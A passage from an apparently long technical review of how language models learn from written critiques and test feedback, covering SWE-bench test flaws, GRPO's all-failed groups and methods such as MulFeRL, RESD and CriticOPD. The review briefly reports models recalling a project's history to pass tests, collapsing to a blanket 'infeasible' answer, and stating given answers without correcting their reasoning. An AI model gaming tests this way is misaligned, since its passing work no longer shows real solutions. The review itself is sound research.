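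Precision also depends on how common errors are, and all of these solutions ended in a wrong answer. Suppose a critic flags 60% of faulty steps and 5% of sound ones. If 40% of the steps are faulty, 89% of its flags are valid. If only 5% are faulty, its precision drops to 39%. A developer who uses a critic on mostly correct work should therefore expect a larger share of false flags than in this diagnosis.

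Still, the result suggests that a model's written critique can be better feedback than its token probabilities. About a third of the tokens in ordinary on-policy distillation came at points where the teacher, continuing from there, reached the right answer less than a fifth of the time. The researchers also compared pairs of continuations, one that corrected the student's error and one that carried on with it. The teacher scored the correction only 0.24 per token higher without a critique, and 1.47 per token higher with a critique in its context.

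In the paper's training method, CriticOPD, the student rewrites its solution after reading a critique, and the teacher scores the rewrite with access to the same critique. This improved the students' maths results. The critic is given the right answer, so its critiques may be more accurate than those in the diagnosis. The feedback also ends by stating the answer, so part of the benefit could come from the answer rather than from the teacher's ability to recognise errors.

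### Human annotators

Chen and colleagues compared comments by people and by InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, on programs that had failed their tests. They read 50 comments from each source. Of the model's comments, 8% were unrelated to the program's problem, and in another 14% the model found nothing to correct. None of the human comments had either problem. The human comments addressed 1.8 bugs on average, and the model's addressed 1.1.

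In one example, a function should have added a count to each group of numbers, so that (6, 5, 8) became (6, 5, 8, 3). Instead, it returned the group and the count as a pair. InstructGPT wrote, "The function works as intended," while the human annotator explained that the function had not unpacked the group.

The human comments had an advantage, though. Annotators could choose which of several failed programs to comment on, and were told to pick one that looked easy to fix. The researchers then kept a comment only if they found it correct and the annotator's own repair passed the tests. Because of this screening, the absence of irrelevant human comments does not show how often annotators make mistakes. Each annotation took 27 minutes on average and cost $23.

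Models trained with the human comments solved 36% of test problems on the first attempt. Models trained with InstructGPT's comments solved 19% or 25%, depending on how many examples InstructGPT's prompt contained, and the original model solved 26%. The comments may not explain the whole gap, because the refinements also came from different models. InstructGPT wrote the refinements based on its own comments, while a model fine-tuned to write refinements used the human comments. InstructGPT's refinements were often correct even when its comments were not.

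In McAleese and colleagues' study of newer models, however, human contractors caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT, even though they reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. The paper attributes this mostly to their shorter reviews and partly to gaps in their knowledge of particular code libraries. Their critiques contained fewer false claims but missed more real faults. Contractors who edited a draft by CriticGPT were more thorough than those working alone and reported fewer invented faults than CriticGPT did.

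The same team used CriticGPT to re-examine answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated as flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the critique had found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is rough, because CriticGPT had selected the suspicious answers and its critiques may have swayed some reviewers. But it suggests that paid annotators overlook a fair number of faults, and ordinary users' comments do not go through this kind of screening.

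### Test suites

A test runs a program on some input and compares the result with what the test writer expected. The writer often has one solution in mind, and the test may check details of that solution that aren't part of the task. A correct program that handles those details differently then fails.

The best-documented cases come from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and hidden tests grade the change. Some of these tests came with the original human fix and fail on the unmodified code, while others check that the change did not break anything else. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reported that the tests were often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the problem. OpenAI therefore had three experts review each problem and kept 500 problems as SWE-bench Verified.

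Many faulty tests got through anyway. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found that 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description:

- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests insisted on particular details of the implementation.
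- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

Faulty tests are probably more common among problems that a strong model keeps failing, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The flawed problems OpenAI found make up about 16% of all 500, but it audited only part of the benchmark this way.

In one case, the task was to add support for Python's type hints to a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which is named in the human fix but not in the task description. A correct solution without a function of that name fails with the message "cannot import name 'get_annotation'". The solution is then wrongly judged incorrect, even though the message is accurate. A model that acts on the message will add a function to satisfy the tests without improving the solution. In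 another case, the human fix dealt with three problems in a mathematical function, but the description mentioned only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

A test that demands an unstated name rejects almost every correct solution to its problem, so GRPO can't average out such errors as it can random noise. Usually every attempt in the group fails, and the model learns nothing. It is worse if the model remembers the original fix, because training would then reward it for its memory of the project's history. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning recalled a parameter from the release notes of the web framework Django. The tests required that parameter, but the problem description did not.

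OpenAI had recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some of the broken tasks have the opposite flaw, with tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

AI agents that could run the code did much of the checking in the second audit, so it also provides some newer evidence about model critics. The agents and a researcher, who made the final judgement, marked 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, while human engineers marked 249. "Not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task, so the agents seem to have raised few false alarms. They were worse than the engineers at noticing tests that check too little, reporting this as the main fault in 4.1% of tasks, compared with the engineers' 9.4%. But the engineers only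 reviewed tasks that an automated filter had already picked out, so no one knows how many faults both groups missed.

### Critics that fall behind the learner

Even an accurate critic may become less useful during training, because the learner stops making its early mistakes and starts making others. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, studied this with agents in four simulated environments for online shopping, household tasks, science experiments and web search. After each attempt, a critic saw the agent's actions and score and wrote advice, which the agent saw when it tried again. In the full method, ECHO, the critic also trained throughout, with a reward based on how much the agent's score improved.

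The researchers collected failures from early, middle and late in training and had another model describe the cause of each. The common causes changed over time, most clearly in shopping and search. The critic's advice also changed, and in the shopping environment general guidance fell from 62% of critiques to 9%, while critiques that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%.

They then repeated the training with a frozen critic, whose weights never changed. The table gives the final scores for the smaller of their two agents, which has 4 billion parameters.

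| Environment | Ordinary GRPO, no critic | Frozen critic | Critic trained with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 |
| Household tasks | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 |
| Science experiments | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 |
| Web search | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 |

In the science environment, the agent would have done much better with no critic. The larger agent also did worse there with a frozen critic, scoring 72.19 compared with 81.24 without one, but in the other three environments it did slightly better with a frozen critic than with none. Li, Jiang and colleagues suspect that outdated critiques were redundant or irrelevant and that the agent relied on them too much.

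Staleness may be only part of the explanation. The frozen critic appears to have been the original model, which had never trained as a critic, so it may have given poor advice from the start. Staleness fits the shopping runs better, since the frozen critic did well early on and fell behind later. A cleaner experiment would be to train a critic alongside the agent for a while and then freeze it.

Training a critic on score improvements also makes it depend on the scorer. In this study, the critic was prompted to treat the official score as correct and never question it. If the score came from a test suite like the one that requires `get_annotation`, the critic would have to explain why a correct program had failed, and might well invent a bug to do so.

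## When training yields too few correct answers to learn from

Even an accurate comment can fail to teach a model anything. Suppose the model gets a problem wrong and a critic correctly identifies the faulty step. The model tries again, but it can't fix that step, or it makes a new mistake further on. A filter that keeps only correct refinements discards the retry, so the training set has no example for this problem, and the model will probably fail on it again after the next round of training.

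### How hard problems drop out

If each of K retries succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one correct answer is

1 − (1 − q)ᴷ

If each retry has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in eight retries is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If each has a 1% chance, that falls to 8%, and the model would need 69 retries for an even chance of at least one success.

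The table applies this formula to an invented set of 1,000 failed problems, with eight retries each.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Chance that a retry succeeds | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Problems with at least one correct retry | 498 | 171 | 15 |
| Correct retries in total | 2,000 | 240 | 16 |

Hard problems are a fifth of the original set but only about 2% of the problems left after the filter. If the developer trains on every correct retry instead of one per problem, less than 1% of the examples come from hard problems.

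The few hard examples that pass the filter are also less reliable. Suppose the tests accept 1% of wrong answers. About 1% of the accepted retries on the easy problems would then be wrong, compared with about half on the hard ones, where correct retries are as rare as false acceptances. The filter also makes the comments difficult to judge, because when no retry passes, a developer can't tell whether the comment was bad or the model couldn't use a good one.

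GRPO has a similar problem, because every advantage in an all-failed group is zero. This is still true in the many versions that divide each mark's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the marks:

advantage of rollout i = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r + ε)

Here rᵢ is the rollout's mark, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. To update the weights, GRPO multiplies each rollout's advantage by the gradient of its log-probability, which is the change in the weights that would make that rollout more probable, and adds up the results. If all eight marks are 0, every advantage has a numerator of 0, so the sum is 0 too. Li and colleagues give this proof and add that an implementation may also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. That penalty can change the weights, but it carries no information about which answers were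 right.

A group in which every rollout passes also produces zero advantages, so GRPO learns only from mixed groups, which contain both passes and failures. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, a group of eight is mixed with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99% when p is 50%, 57% when p is 10% or 90%, and 8% when p is 1% or 99%. GRPO therefore learns little from problems that the model almost always or almost never solves, whereas filtered imitation overrepresents the easiest problems.

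An occasional success doesn't help much either. Song and colleagues show that a model with a success rate of ε₀ needs on the order of 1/ε₀ rollouts to reliably estimate even the sign of one component of the gradient. At a 1% success rate, that is around a hundred rollouts.

In the early work on ILF, most models could not produce useful retries. The models that Scheurer and colleagues found able to apply comments, in both 2022 and 2023, had 175 billion parameters, and a smaller model would not have been able to use even good comments. Chen and colleagues used a separate model to write the refinements, so the model they wanted to improve did not need to be able to apply comments itself.

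Some much smaller models can now revise their work, but others still can't. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* applied SDPO to Qwen3-4B-Base, which has not been fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the model's performance fell to almost zero. The paper suggests that such a model can't make sense of the feedback in its prompt. But in Li and colleagues' experiments, SDPO raised the average score of another base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, from 30.16 to 38.83.

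### Getting a correct answer out of an all-failed group

MulFeRL requests comments only when GRPO has nothing to learn from. For each problem, the model first writes eight solutions without help, and the verifier grades them.

1. If some pass and some fail, the model trains on the group with GRPO.
2. If all pass, training skips the problem.
3. If all fail, a feedback writer comments on the solutions in pairs and merges the four comments into one, which names the root mistake and lists steps to fix it. The model writes eight new solutions with this comment in view.
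4. If the new group is mixed, GRPO applies. If all the new solutions pass, a separate loss applies. If all fail again, the model gets one more comment and eight more attempts, and after that training moves on without an update.

The separate loss is needed because GRPO would give eight successful retries zero advantages and so ignore the comments that worked best. Li and colleagues instead compare the two groups. They pair each successful retry with a randomly chosen failure from the round before, and minimize

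−log σ(τ(s⁺ − s⁻ − γ))

The score s is the log-probability the current model gives a solution minus the log-probability the original model gives it, averaged over tokens. The success's score is s⁺ and the failure's is s⁻. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the constants τ and γ set the scale and an optional margin, respectively. The loss falls as the success gains probability relative to the failure. The comment is still in the model's context when s⁺ is computed, as in MulFeRL's GRPO update after a comment.

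If each retry passes with probability q, all eight pass with probability q⁸, which is 43% when q is 90% and 0.4% when q is 50%. The extra loss can therefore matter only if comments often turn a problem the model always fails into one it nearly always solves. A comment that helps that much probably contains much of the solution, even though the prompt forbids the feedback writer to reveal the final answer.

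Li and colleagues trained two models on 4,000 maths problems, using feedback written by GPT-4o, and tested them without feedback. The scores below are averages over five maths benchmarks and three benchmarks of science and general reasoning.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.34 | 30.16 |
| GRPO | 61.24 | 39.58 |
| Critique-GRPO | 63.65 | 42.83 |
| Imitation of GPT-4o at a similar API cost | 66.22 | 44.11 |
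| MulFeRL | 68.36 | 46.26 |
| MulFeRL without retries | 61.26 | 39.61 |
| MulFeRL without the loss for all-passing retries | 65.96 | 42.54 |

Removing the retries lowers the first model's score by seven points. But MulFeRL without retries is GRPO, so this ablation only repeats the comparison between the whole method and GRPO, and doesn't separate the effect of the comments from the effect of up to 16 extra attempts at each failed problem. An indirect check suggests that the comments matter. With the extra attempts available in both cases, the average was 65.62 when the original Qwen3-4B wrote the comments and 61.32 when a model with 1.7 billion parameters did. The imitation result also makes the improvement less impressive, since a developer who spent about the same amount on GPT-4o and copied its outputs would have got most of it.

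*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes GOLF, a method that puts a corrected answer back into the original group of attempts. The model receives the failed attempts at a problem and the critiques of them in a single prompt, and writes a set of refinements. If every original attempt failed but at least one refinement is correct, a correct refinement replaces a randomly chosen failure. A group of eight then has an average mark of 1/8, so the refinement's advantage is +0.875 and each remaining failure's is −0.125. The update makes the model more likely to produce the refinement when given only the question, and gives extra weight to tokens that the model would seldom have written without help.

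In the open-ended tasks, this reduced the frequency of all-failed groups by 32%. Inserting refinements into every group worked less well than inserting them only where the model was doing poorly. Huang and colleagues also found that the average maths score fell by 4.9% when they removed the critiques from the prompt and by 6.6% when they removed the other failed attempts. Several wrong solutions to the same problem may each contain a useful idea, so a model can learn from its own failures even when the critic adds little.

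To see whether training had made more problems solvable, Huang and colleagues gave models up to 128 attempts at each problem in two maths competitions. The model trained with GOLF solved more problems than either the original model or one trained with GRPO. This is better evidence of progress on hard problems than a higher average score, which can come from more consistent answers to problems the model could already solve.

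Song and colleagues have another way to learn from retries that all pass. They calculate each second attempt's advantage by subtracting the average score of the first attempts from its score. If all first attempts fail and all second attempts pass, every second attempt gets an advantage of +1, and training makes the model more likely to produce those answers on the first attempt. If they subtracted the average of the second attempts instead, and a comment brought the success rate to 99%, a group of eight retries would produce no update 92% of the time. If every attempt fails in both rounds, the advantages are zero with either average.

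In one of their tasks, the model had to find the shortest route through a grid with obstacles, or answer "infeasible" if there was no route. Under ordinary GRPO, it came to answer "infeasible" for every grid. All its attempts then failed on any grid that had a route and passed on any grid that had none. The advantages were zero in both cases, so GRPO could not correct the behavior.

The critic's comments helped the model find correct routes. In one example, the model claimed it could not move down from the second cell, the critic pointed out that it could, and the model's second attempt gave a correct route. After training with comments, the model solved 83% of the puzzles on its first attempt, compared with 38.5% under ordinary GRPO. The 38.5% figure is presumably close to the share of grids without a route.

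However, the 235-billion-parameter critic in this example also listed every cell on the route, so the 8-billion-parameter learner only had to turn the list into moves. The result may therefore reflect the value of a worked answer as much as the value of a hint. The gains were much smaller on competition maths, where a comment is less likely to contain the whole solution. Accuracy on one benchmark was 54.8%, compared with 52.6% for GRPO.

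### Learning when no attempt succeeds

In principle, a model can learn from a failed attempt through self-distillation without ever producing a correct one. In practice, the teacher's context in SDPO often also includes a successful attempt at the same problem.

In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed this help by sampling only one rollout per problem, which left the teacher with only the raw feedback from the environment. On a task of labelling financial terms in company filings, SDPO learned much less than it did with eight rollouts. Its best checkpoint with one rollout scored 40.93%, barely above the untrained model's 39.28%. Raw output often shows that an attempt failed but not which decision caused the failure.

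One remedy, reflection-enhanced self-distillation (RESD), has the model interpret the output first. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and adds any general lesson to a "playbook" that persists through training. It also stores successful solutions. The teacher receives all this material, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions without receiving it.

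RESD helped most on a task that the model almost never solved at the start. The model had to write programs in an unfamiliar language to check whether a tape of coloured symbols contained a certain pattern. Here are the proportions of problems solved on this task, on a simulation of bouncing objects and on the financial task.

| | Tape programs | Bouncing objects | Financial labels |
|---|---|---|---|
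| Untrained model | 0.38% | 0.00% | 39.28% |
| SDPO, one rollout | 0.95% | 1.00% | 40.93% |
| SDPO that also trains on its own successes | 0.57% | 1.00% | 50.25% |
| RESD, one rollout | 35.80% | 4.25% | 53.66% |

On the financial task, most of the improvement over SDPO came from also training on successful attempts, which has little to do with interpreting failures. On the tape task, where the model almost never succeeded at first, training on successes made no useful difference. Removing the reflections lowered the share of test cases passed from 77% to 51%.

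Zhang and colleagues also sampled four answers to each financial question to see where the model improved. With eight rollouts, SDPO mainly increased the number of questions that the model answered correctly all four times. With one rollout and reflections, training reduced the number that it got wrong all four times, which is the opposite of the bias towards easy problems that a filter creates.

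Reflections can also be bad feedback. In one example, the model's first program referred to a state that did not exist and failed every test. The second passed 84% of the test cases but rejected some tapes because they began with a symbol outside the pattern. The model concluded that it should skip such symbols. The third program did so and passed 96%, but the advice was incomplete and introduced a new bug, an infinite loop when the tape ran out. The tests exposed the bug, so the next reflection corrected the advice, and the fourth program passed every test.

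Without such detailed tests, the incomplete advice might have stayed in the playbook. A false lesson in the playbook can influence the teacher on every later problem, whereas a false comment in SDPO affects the update for one answer. RESD removes lessons that the model has marked as harmful at least as often as helpful, but a false lesson may stay if the model wrongly marks it as helpful.

Training with RESD was also unstable at times. On the bouncing-object task, performance declined after about 60 steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest using reflections to reach a reasonable success rate and then switching to GRPO.

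Variational policy distillation (VPD) trains the teacher as well as the student. The teacher learns to give successful attempts a higher probability than the student does, and failed attempts a lower one. The loss treats successes and failures separately, so a group of attempts that all failed can still contribute to the teacher's training. For tasks without detailed feedback, another successful attempt at the same problem can serve as the feedback. If there is no such attempt, the model can write a critique of its own failure.

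With these self-critiques as feedback, Qwen3-8B scored 78.14% on science questions when trained with VPD and 74.87% with SDPO. The scores were similar with successful attempts as feedback, at 77.15% and 74.44%. These averages don't isolate the questions on which every attempt failed. The model already answered 48% of the questions correctly before training, so most groups of attempts probably contained at least one success. The experiment shows that self-critiques can replace successful examples on moderately difficult tasks, but not that they help with problems the model never solves.

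Another option is to train the model to predict the feedback. It can then learn from every failed attempt that receives a comment, whether or not a retry succeeds. When Song and colleagues added this prediction task to reinforcement learning over two attempts, first-attempt accuracy on the grid puzzles rose to 90.5%, compared with 83% for learning from the second attempts. Using a simplified mathematical model, they prove that rewards from rare successes may change a language model's internal representations in only a few directions, while predicting comments can change them in others. They don't prove that these changes improve the answers.

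The benefit may not carry over to harder material. Li and colleagues compared the same method with GRPO. It scored 62.78 against GRPO's 61.24 on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but 39.13 against 39.58 on the other model.

The comments also have to vary for prediction to help. Song and colleagues' critic ends each comment with a verdict on whether the attempt was correct. On a problem that the model never solves, an accurate critic always gives the same verdict, so the model can predict it without understanding the problem. The model can then learn about the problem only from the rest of the comment, such as the location of the error. Forward prediction failed in a similar way in the 2016 dialogue experiments, where one kind of reply dominated.

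Models can also learn to predict tool output, as the agents in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* do. Song and colleagues compare their approach to the Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained partly on records of what the Python interpreter does as programs run.

Tool output has an advantage over a critic's opinion here because it can be a correct target even when the attached verdict is unfair, as with the import error in the `get_annotation` example.

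### Which remedies need a verifier or a reference answer

All these studies graded attempts in some way to decide which had succeeded. The methods differ in what a model can still learn when every attempt and retry fails.

| Method | Source of the marks | If every attempt and retry fails |
|---|---|---|
| MulFeRL | Answer checker | No update |
| GOLF | Answer checker, tests or a model judge | No refinement to insert |
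| Learning from second attempts (Song and colleagues) | Answer checker or a model judge | No update |
| Predicting comments (Song and colleagues) | Answer checker or a model judge | Still learns to predict the comment |
| RESD | Tests or known labels | Still learns from the reflection |
| VPD | Tests or known answers | Still learns from the critique |

The first three methods need marks. For maths, the checker needs the final answer. GOLF's maths experiments depend even more on the reference answer, because the critic is given it too. That makes the critiques more reliable, but the results don't show how GOLF would do with a critic that had to solve the problem itself. MulFeRL's feedback writer, by contrast, is told only that the solutions have failed.

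For tasks such as creative writing and general conversation, Huang and colleagues used a model to judge each answer against a reference answer by GPT-4o. The judge also wrote the critiques, so one mistake could affect both the advice and the reward, as it can in Critique-GRPO. Tests written independently of the critic would offer some protection against this. GPT-4o also judged the final evaluation, so the reported gains could partly reflect its preferences.

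Self-distillation and feedback prediction don't need marks for their basic loss, so a developer could use them where there is no verifier or reference answer. The developer would then have no check on whether the comments are true. RESD and VPD would also lose part of their method, since RESD uses the marks to decide when to write a reflection and VPD uses them to train the teacher.

Learning from failures in this way can go wrong even when answers are marked. In the VPD paper's tests on difficult maths problems, SDPO's training collapsed. VPD delayed the collapse, but ordinary GRPO still gave the best results, scoring 83.8% on one benchmark. The paper suggests that imprecise feedback may have limited the model's exploration and reinforced incorrect steps.

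## Experiments that weaken or corrupt the feedback during training

The comments in most of the experiments so far came from a strong model, a critic that knew the right answer or a working test suite. Several groups have trained models on poorer feedback to find out how much its quality matters. They used a weaker writer, deleted part of each comment or attached comments to the wrong problem, and then tested the trained model without any feedback. None of them trained a model on deliberately false comments, so the evidence about wrong feedback is indirect.

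### Weaker feedback writers

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct using each of four methods with each of four feedback writers. The weakest writer was Qwen3-1.7B. Another was a frozen copy of the learner, so the learner was in effect commenting on its own attempts. RLTF in the table is Song and colleagues' method, which uses reinforcement learning over two attempts and also trains the model to predict the comment. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO, which uses no comments, scored 61.24.

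| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Frozen copy of the learner | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | 57.86 | 60.06 | 60.84 | 61.51 |
| RLTF | 58.42 | 59.74 | 62.36 | 62.78 |
| Critique-GRPO | 58.18 | 61.35 | 62.12 | 63.65 |
| MulFeRL | 61.32 | 65.62 | 66.84 | 68.36 |

When Qwen3-1.7B wrote the comments, SDPO, RLTF and Critique-GRPO all scored about three points below GRPO, which trains on the marks alone, and MulFeRL matched it. When GPT-4o wrote the comments, all four methods beat GRPO, although SDPO did so by only 0.27 points.

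When the learner critiqued its own attempts, only MulFeRL clearly benefited, beating GRPO by 4.38 points. Critique-GRPO gained 0.11 points, and the other two methods fell below GRPO. So whether a model can improve through its own critiques seems to depend a lot on the training method.

MulFeRL was also the most sensitive to which model wrote the feedback. Its score fell by 7.04 points when Qwen3-1.7B replaced GPT-4o, while SDPO's fell by 3.65. But MulFeRL started from a higher score, and its answer check limits how far bad feedback can lower it. If the comments are useless, the retries fail, training skips those problems, and the rest of the run is ordinary GRPO.

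SDPO has no such floor, because it trains on how the comment changes the teacher's predictions, whether or not the comment leads to a right answer. It may still use fewer comments than one would expect. Hübotter and colleagues' template gives the teacher a successful attempt at the same problem if the group contains one, and in that case omits the environment's feedback. SDPO can also run without comments. On science questions and tool use, where the environment returned only scores, SDPO used successful attempts as the feedback and reached 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. If Li and colleagues kept this template, SDPO's teacher received Qwen3-1.7B's comments only when every attempt had failed, which is also when MulFeRL uses them. The main difference between the two methods would then be the answer check after the retry.

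RLTF has another weakness. It trains the model to predict each comment, so a poor comment is itself a training target.

Critique-GRPO's result is harder to explain, because the method also uses refinements only when every first attempt fails, and it can check them against the known answer. The reason may be that it trains the model to produce the refinement from the question alone, while MulFeRL keeps the comment in the context. A refinement that reaches the right answer after a confused critique may contain reasoning that makes little sense without that critique.

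The method may also be part of the problem. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, Critique-GRPO lowered a 1.7-billion-parameter student's average score from 34.07 to 31.85, even though its critic had the right answers. Ordinary GRPO raised the average to 45.38.

Li and colleagues' comparison changes the model that writes the comments, which changes everything about the comments at once. We therefore can't tell whether Qwen3-1.7B's comments did damage because they were false, vague or irrelevant.

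### How much of the gain comes from trying again

CriticOPD allows a closer look, because its ablations keep the same critic and change what the student reads. The method works like this:

1. The student solves a maths problem. If the answer is right, training proceeds as in ordinary on-policy distillation, with the teacher scoring each token.
2. If the answer is wrong, the teacher becomes the critic. It receives the right answer and lists the errors in the solution. For each error it quotes the faulty sentence and explains what to do instead.
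3. The student keeps its solution up to the end of the paragraph with the last listed error and discards the rest. It reads the critique, to which the method adds the right answer, and writes a new ending.
4. The teacher scores the new ending with the critique in its context, and the student trains on those scores without the critique.

The method doesn't check whether the new ending reaches the right answer, so unlike MulFeRL, it has no protection against a critique that misleads the student. It relies instead on a critic that has the right answer.

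The table shows the student's average score on six maths benchmarks after one training run with each kind of feedback. The generic message was only that the solution contained errors and that the student should redo it.

| Feedback on wrong solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Critique and right answer | 54.57 |
| Critique only | 53.72 |
| Generic message | 53.11 |
| Right answer only | 48.67 |
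| None (ordinary on-policy distillation) | 50.18 |

Removing the critique but keeping the answer lowered the student's score by 5.90 points, to below its score with no feedback. The paper suggests that the student then wrote endings that reached the given answer without correcting the derivation, and so learned to state answers instead of working them out. The feedback was always true, but the student could follow it without fixing its mistake.

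Using the generic message instead of the full feedback lowered the score by only 1.46 points. In a repeat of this comparison with three training runs, the average scores were 50.08 for ordinary on-policy distillation, 52.87 with the generic message and 54.65 with the full feedback. The generic message therefore preserved 2.79 of the 4.57 points gained with the full feedback, or about 61%.

Some of that 61% of the gain may come from where the student restarted, rather than from trying again. In the generic version, the critic still read each wrong solution, and the student restarted after the last error the critic had found. Although the message was uninformative, the student could infer from the restart position roughly where the solution had gone wrong. A fairer test of retrying would restart the solution at a random point or from the beginning.

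Another ablation, which left the right answer out of the feedback, suggests that the restart position matters. When the feedback contained only the first error on the critic's list, the student restarted after that error and averaged 51.56. The average was 53.31 with the first three errors and 53.72 with all of them. Specific advice about one error therefore did worse than the generic message, which came with a restart after the last error. Each score comes from a single run, but the one-error score is below the others by more than the usual variation between runs, which was around half a point or less.

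These results also give some idea of how much low recall lowers scores. The paper limited the length of the critiques, which cut many of them off before the critic had listed every error. With a limit of 512 tokens, 79% of the critiques were truncated and the average score was 51.72, about two points lower than with a limit that truncated 6%.

Longer answers also account for some of the gain. The student averaged 10,200 tokens per response after CriticOPD, compared with 5,300 after ordinary on-policy distillation. The generic message made answers longer too, as did FastOPD, a method that uses no critiques and trains only on the first 8,192 tokens of each response. FastOPD's average score was 52.55, close to the generic message's 52.87.

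When all responses over 16,000 tokens were counted as wrong, the differences nearly disappeared. Ordinary on-policy distillation scored 49.99, the full feedback 50.32 and the generic message 50.86. The content of the critiques helped only when the student could write up to 32,000 tokens.

When the teacher scored the new ending without reading the critique, the three-run average fell from 54.65 to 52.26, a loss of about half the full gain. The student still read the critique before rewriting. A false critique could therefore do harm both by steering the student's new ending and by raising the teacher's score for it.

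### True feedback in an unhelpful form

Correct, complete feedback can still be hard to learn from. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a form of self-distillation and changed only what the teacher saw. In one version the teacher saw a correct reference solution, and in the other it saw the model's own solution, corrected step by step by a 32-billion-parameter critic. The critic copied the correct steps word for word and rewrote the wrong ones, keeping as close as it could to the model's approach.

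The researchers then sampled 12 answers to each of 30 test problems. After training with the step-by-step critiques, 35.8% of the answers were right, compared with 30.6% with the reference solutions and 19.7% with GRPO. The most common of the 12 answers was right on 56.7% of the problems with the critiques, 43.3% with the reference solutions and 26.7% with GRPO.

The test is small. The critiques beat the reference solutions by about 19 of 360 answers, or by four problems if we score each problem by its most common answer. Kara and Ersoy also picked the best checkpoint for each measure by its score on the test problems, which somewhat inflates all the results. The critic was given the reference solution, so the experiment compares two ways of presenting much the same information.

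The advantages assigned to each token show why the form of the feedback could matter. In one example, the model had solved the problem correctly, but with a different method and wording from the reference solution. When the teacher was given the reference solution, it assigned negative advantages to almost every token of the model's solution, so training would have made correct work less likely. When the teacher was given the step-by-step critique, all the advantages were positive. In another example, where the model had made an error, the critique caused the advantages to drop sharply just after the faulty step, while those for the earlier steps remained positive.

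Praise could backfire when the critic didn't repeat the step it was praising. If it wrote only "This step is correct", the advantages on that correct step were mostly negative. Kara and Ersoy suspect that copying causes this. Language models tend to assign high probability to text already in their context, so repeating a step makes it more likely, while only mentioning it does not.

If Kara and Ersoy are right, a critic that overlooks an error and copies the faulty step would make the error more likely. They avoided most such cases by using only problems that the critic could solve itself and that the model sometimes solved. They did find that the method was limited when solutions were unfinished. In one case, the model had started guessing and run out of tokens, so the critic wrote its own complete solution, and the advantages became as diffuse as with a reference solution.

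An earlier failure involved long comments. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) put the feedback before the prompt during training, as Luo and colleagues later did.

Short labels worked as feedback in one experiment. Researchers used a reward model to sort summaries of Reddit posts into five levels, which they labelled "Excellent", "Good", "Mediocre", "Bad" and "Horrible". GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries half the time when comparing them with those from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that had used about six times as many training prompts. The words themselves seem to have helped, since a similar method that marked the five levels with new, meaningless tokens won only 36% of its comparisons with PPO.

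When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote free-form comments instead, the model did not measurably improve. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 51% of the time. The reward model gave the trained model an average score of 2.82, compared with 2.89 for the starting model and 3.58 for the model trained with labels.

The comparison isn't quite fair to long comments, because the labels came from a reward model trained on human preferences and the run with comments used fewer prompts. Long comments are also harder to use in practice. The model could learn what "Excellent" meant because the word came before thousands of good summaries, but a particular long comment may occur only once in the training data, and it isn't obvious which one a user should put in front of a request.

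### Critiques that belong to another problem

Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, tested irrelevant critiques directly. In their method, CGD, the student first answers a question. A stronger teacher writes a critique of the answer and then, with the critique in view, a refined answer. The student trains to produce the refined answer from the question, its own first answer and the critique, by minimizing

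−log p(refined answer | question, first answer, critique)

Unlike ILF, CGD keeps the comment in the training prompt. At test time the student receives only the question, so CGD relies on training to improve the student's answers even without the comment.

Training with CGD on 100,000 questions raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average on five maths benchmarks from 41.3 to 46.9. The results were much worse when the training prompts left out the critiques but the refined answers stayed the same. The paper reports a relative difference of up to 114% on the AMC23 benchmark, where the version with critiques scored more than twice as high.

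For the relevance test, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues took about 10,000 problems and changed only the critique in the prompt. They used the original critique, a critique of a different problem, or the sentence "The answer is incorrect. Please review and provide a corrected solution." The results are averages over three training runs. The last row shows the model's results before training.

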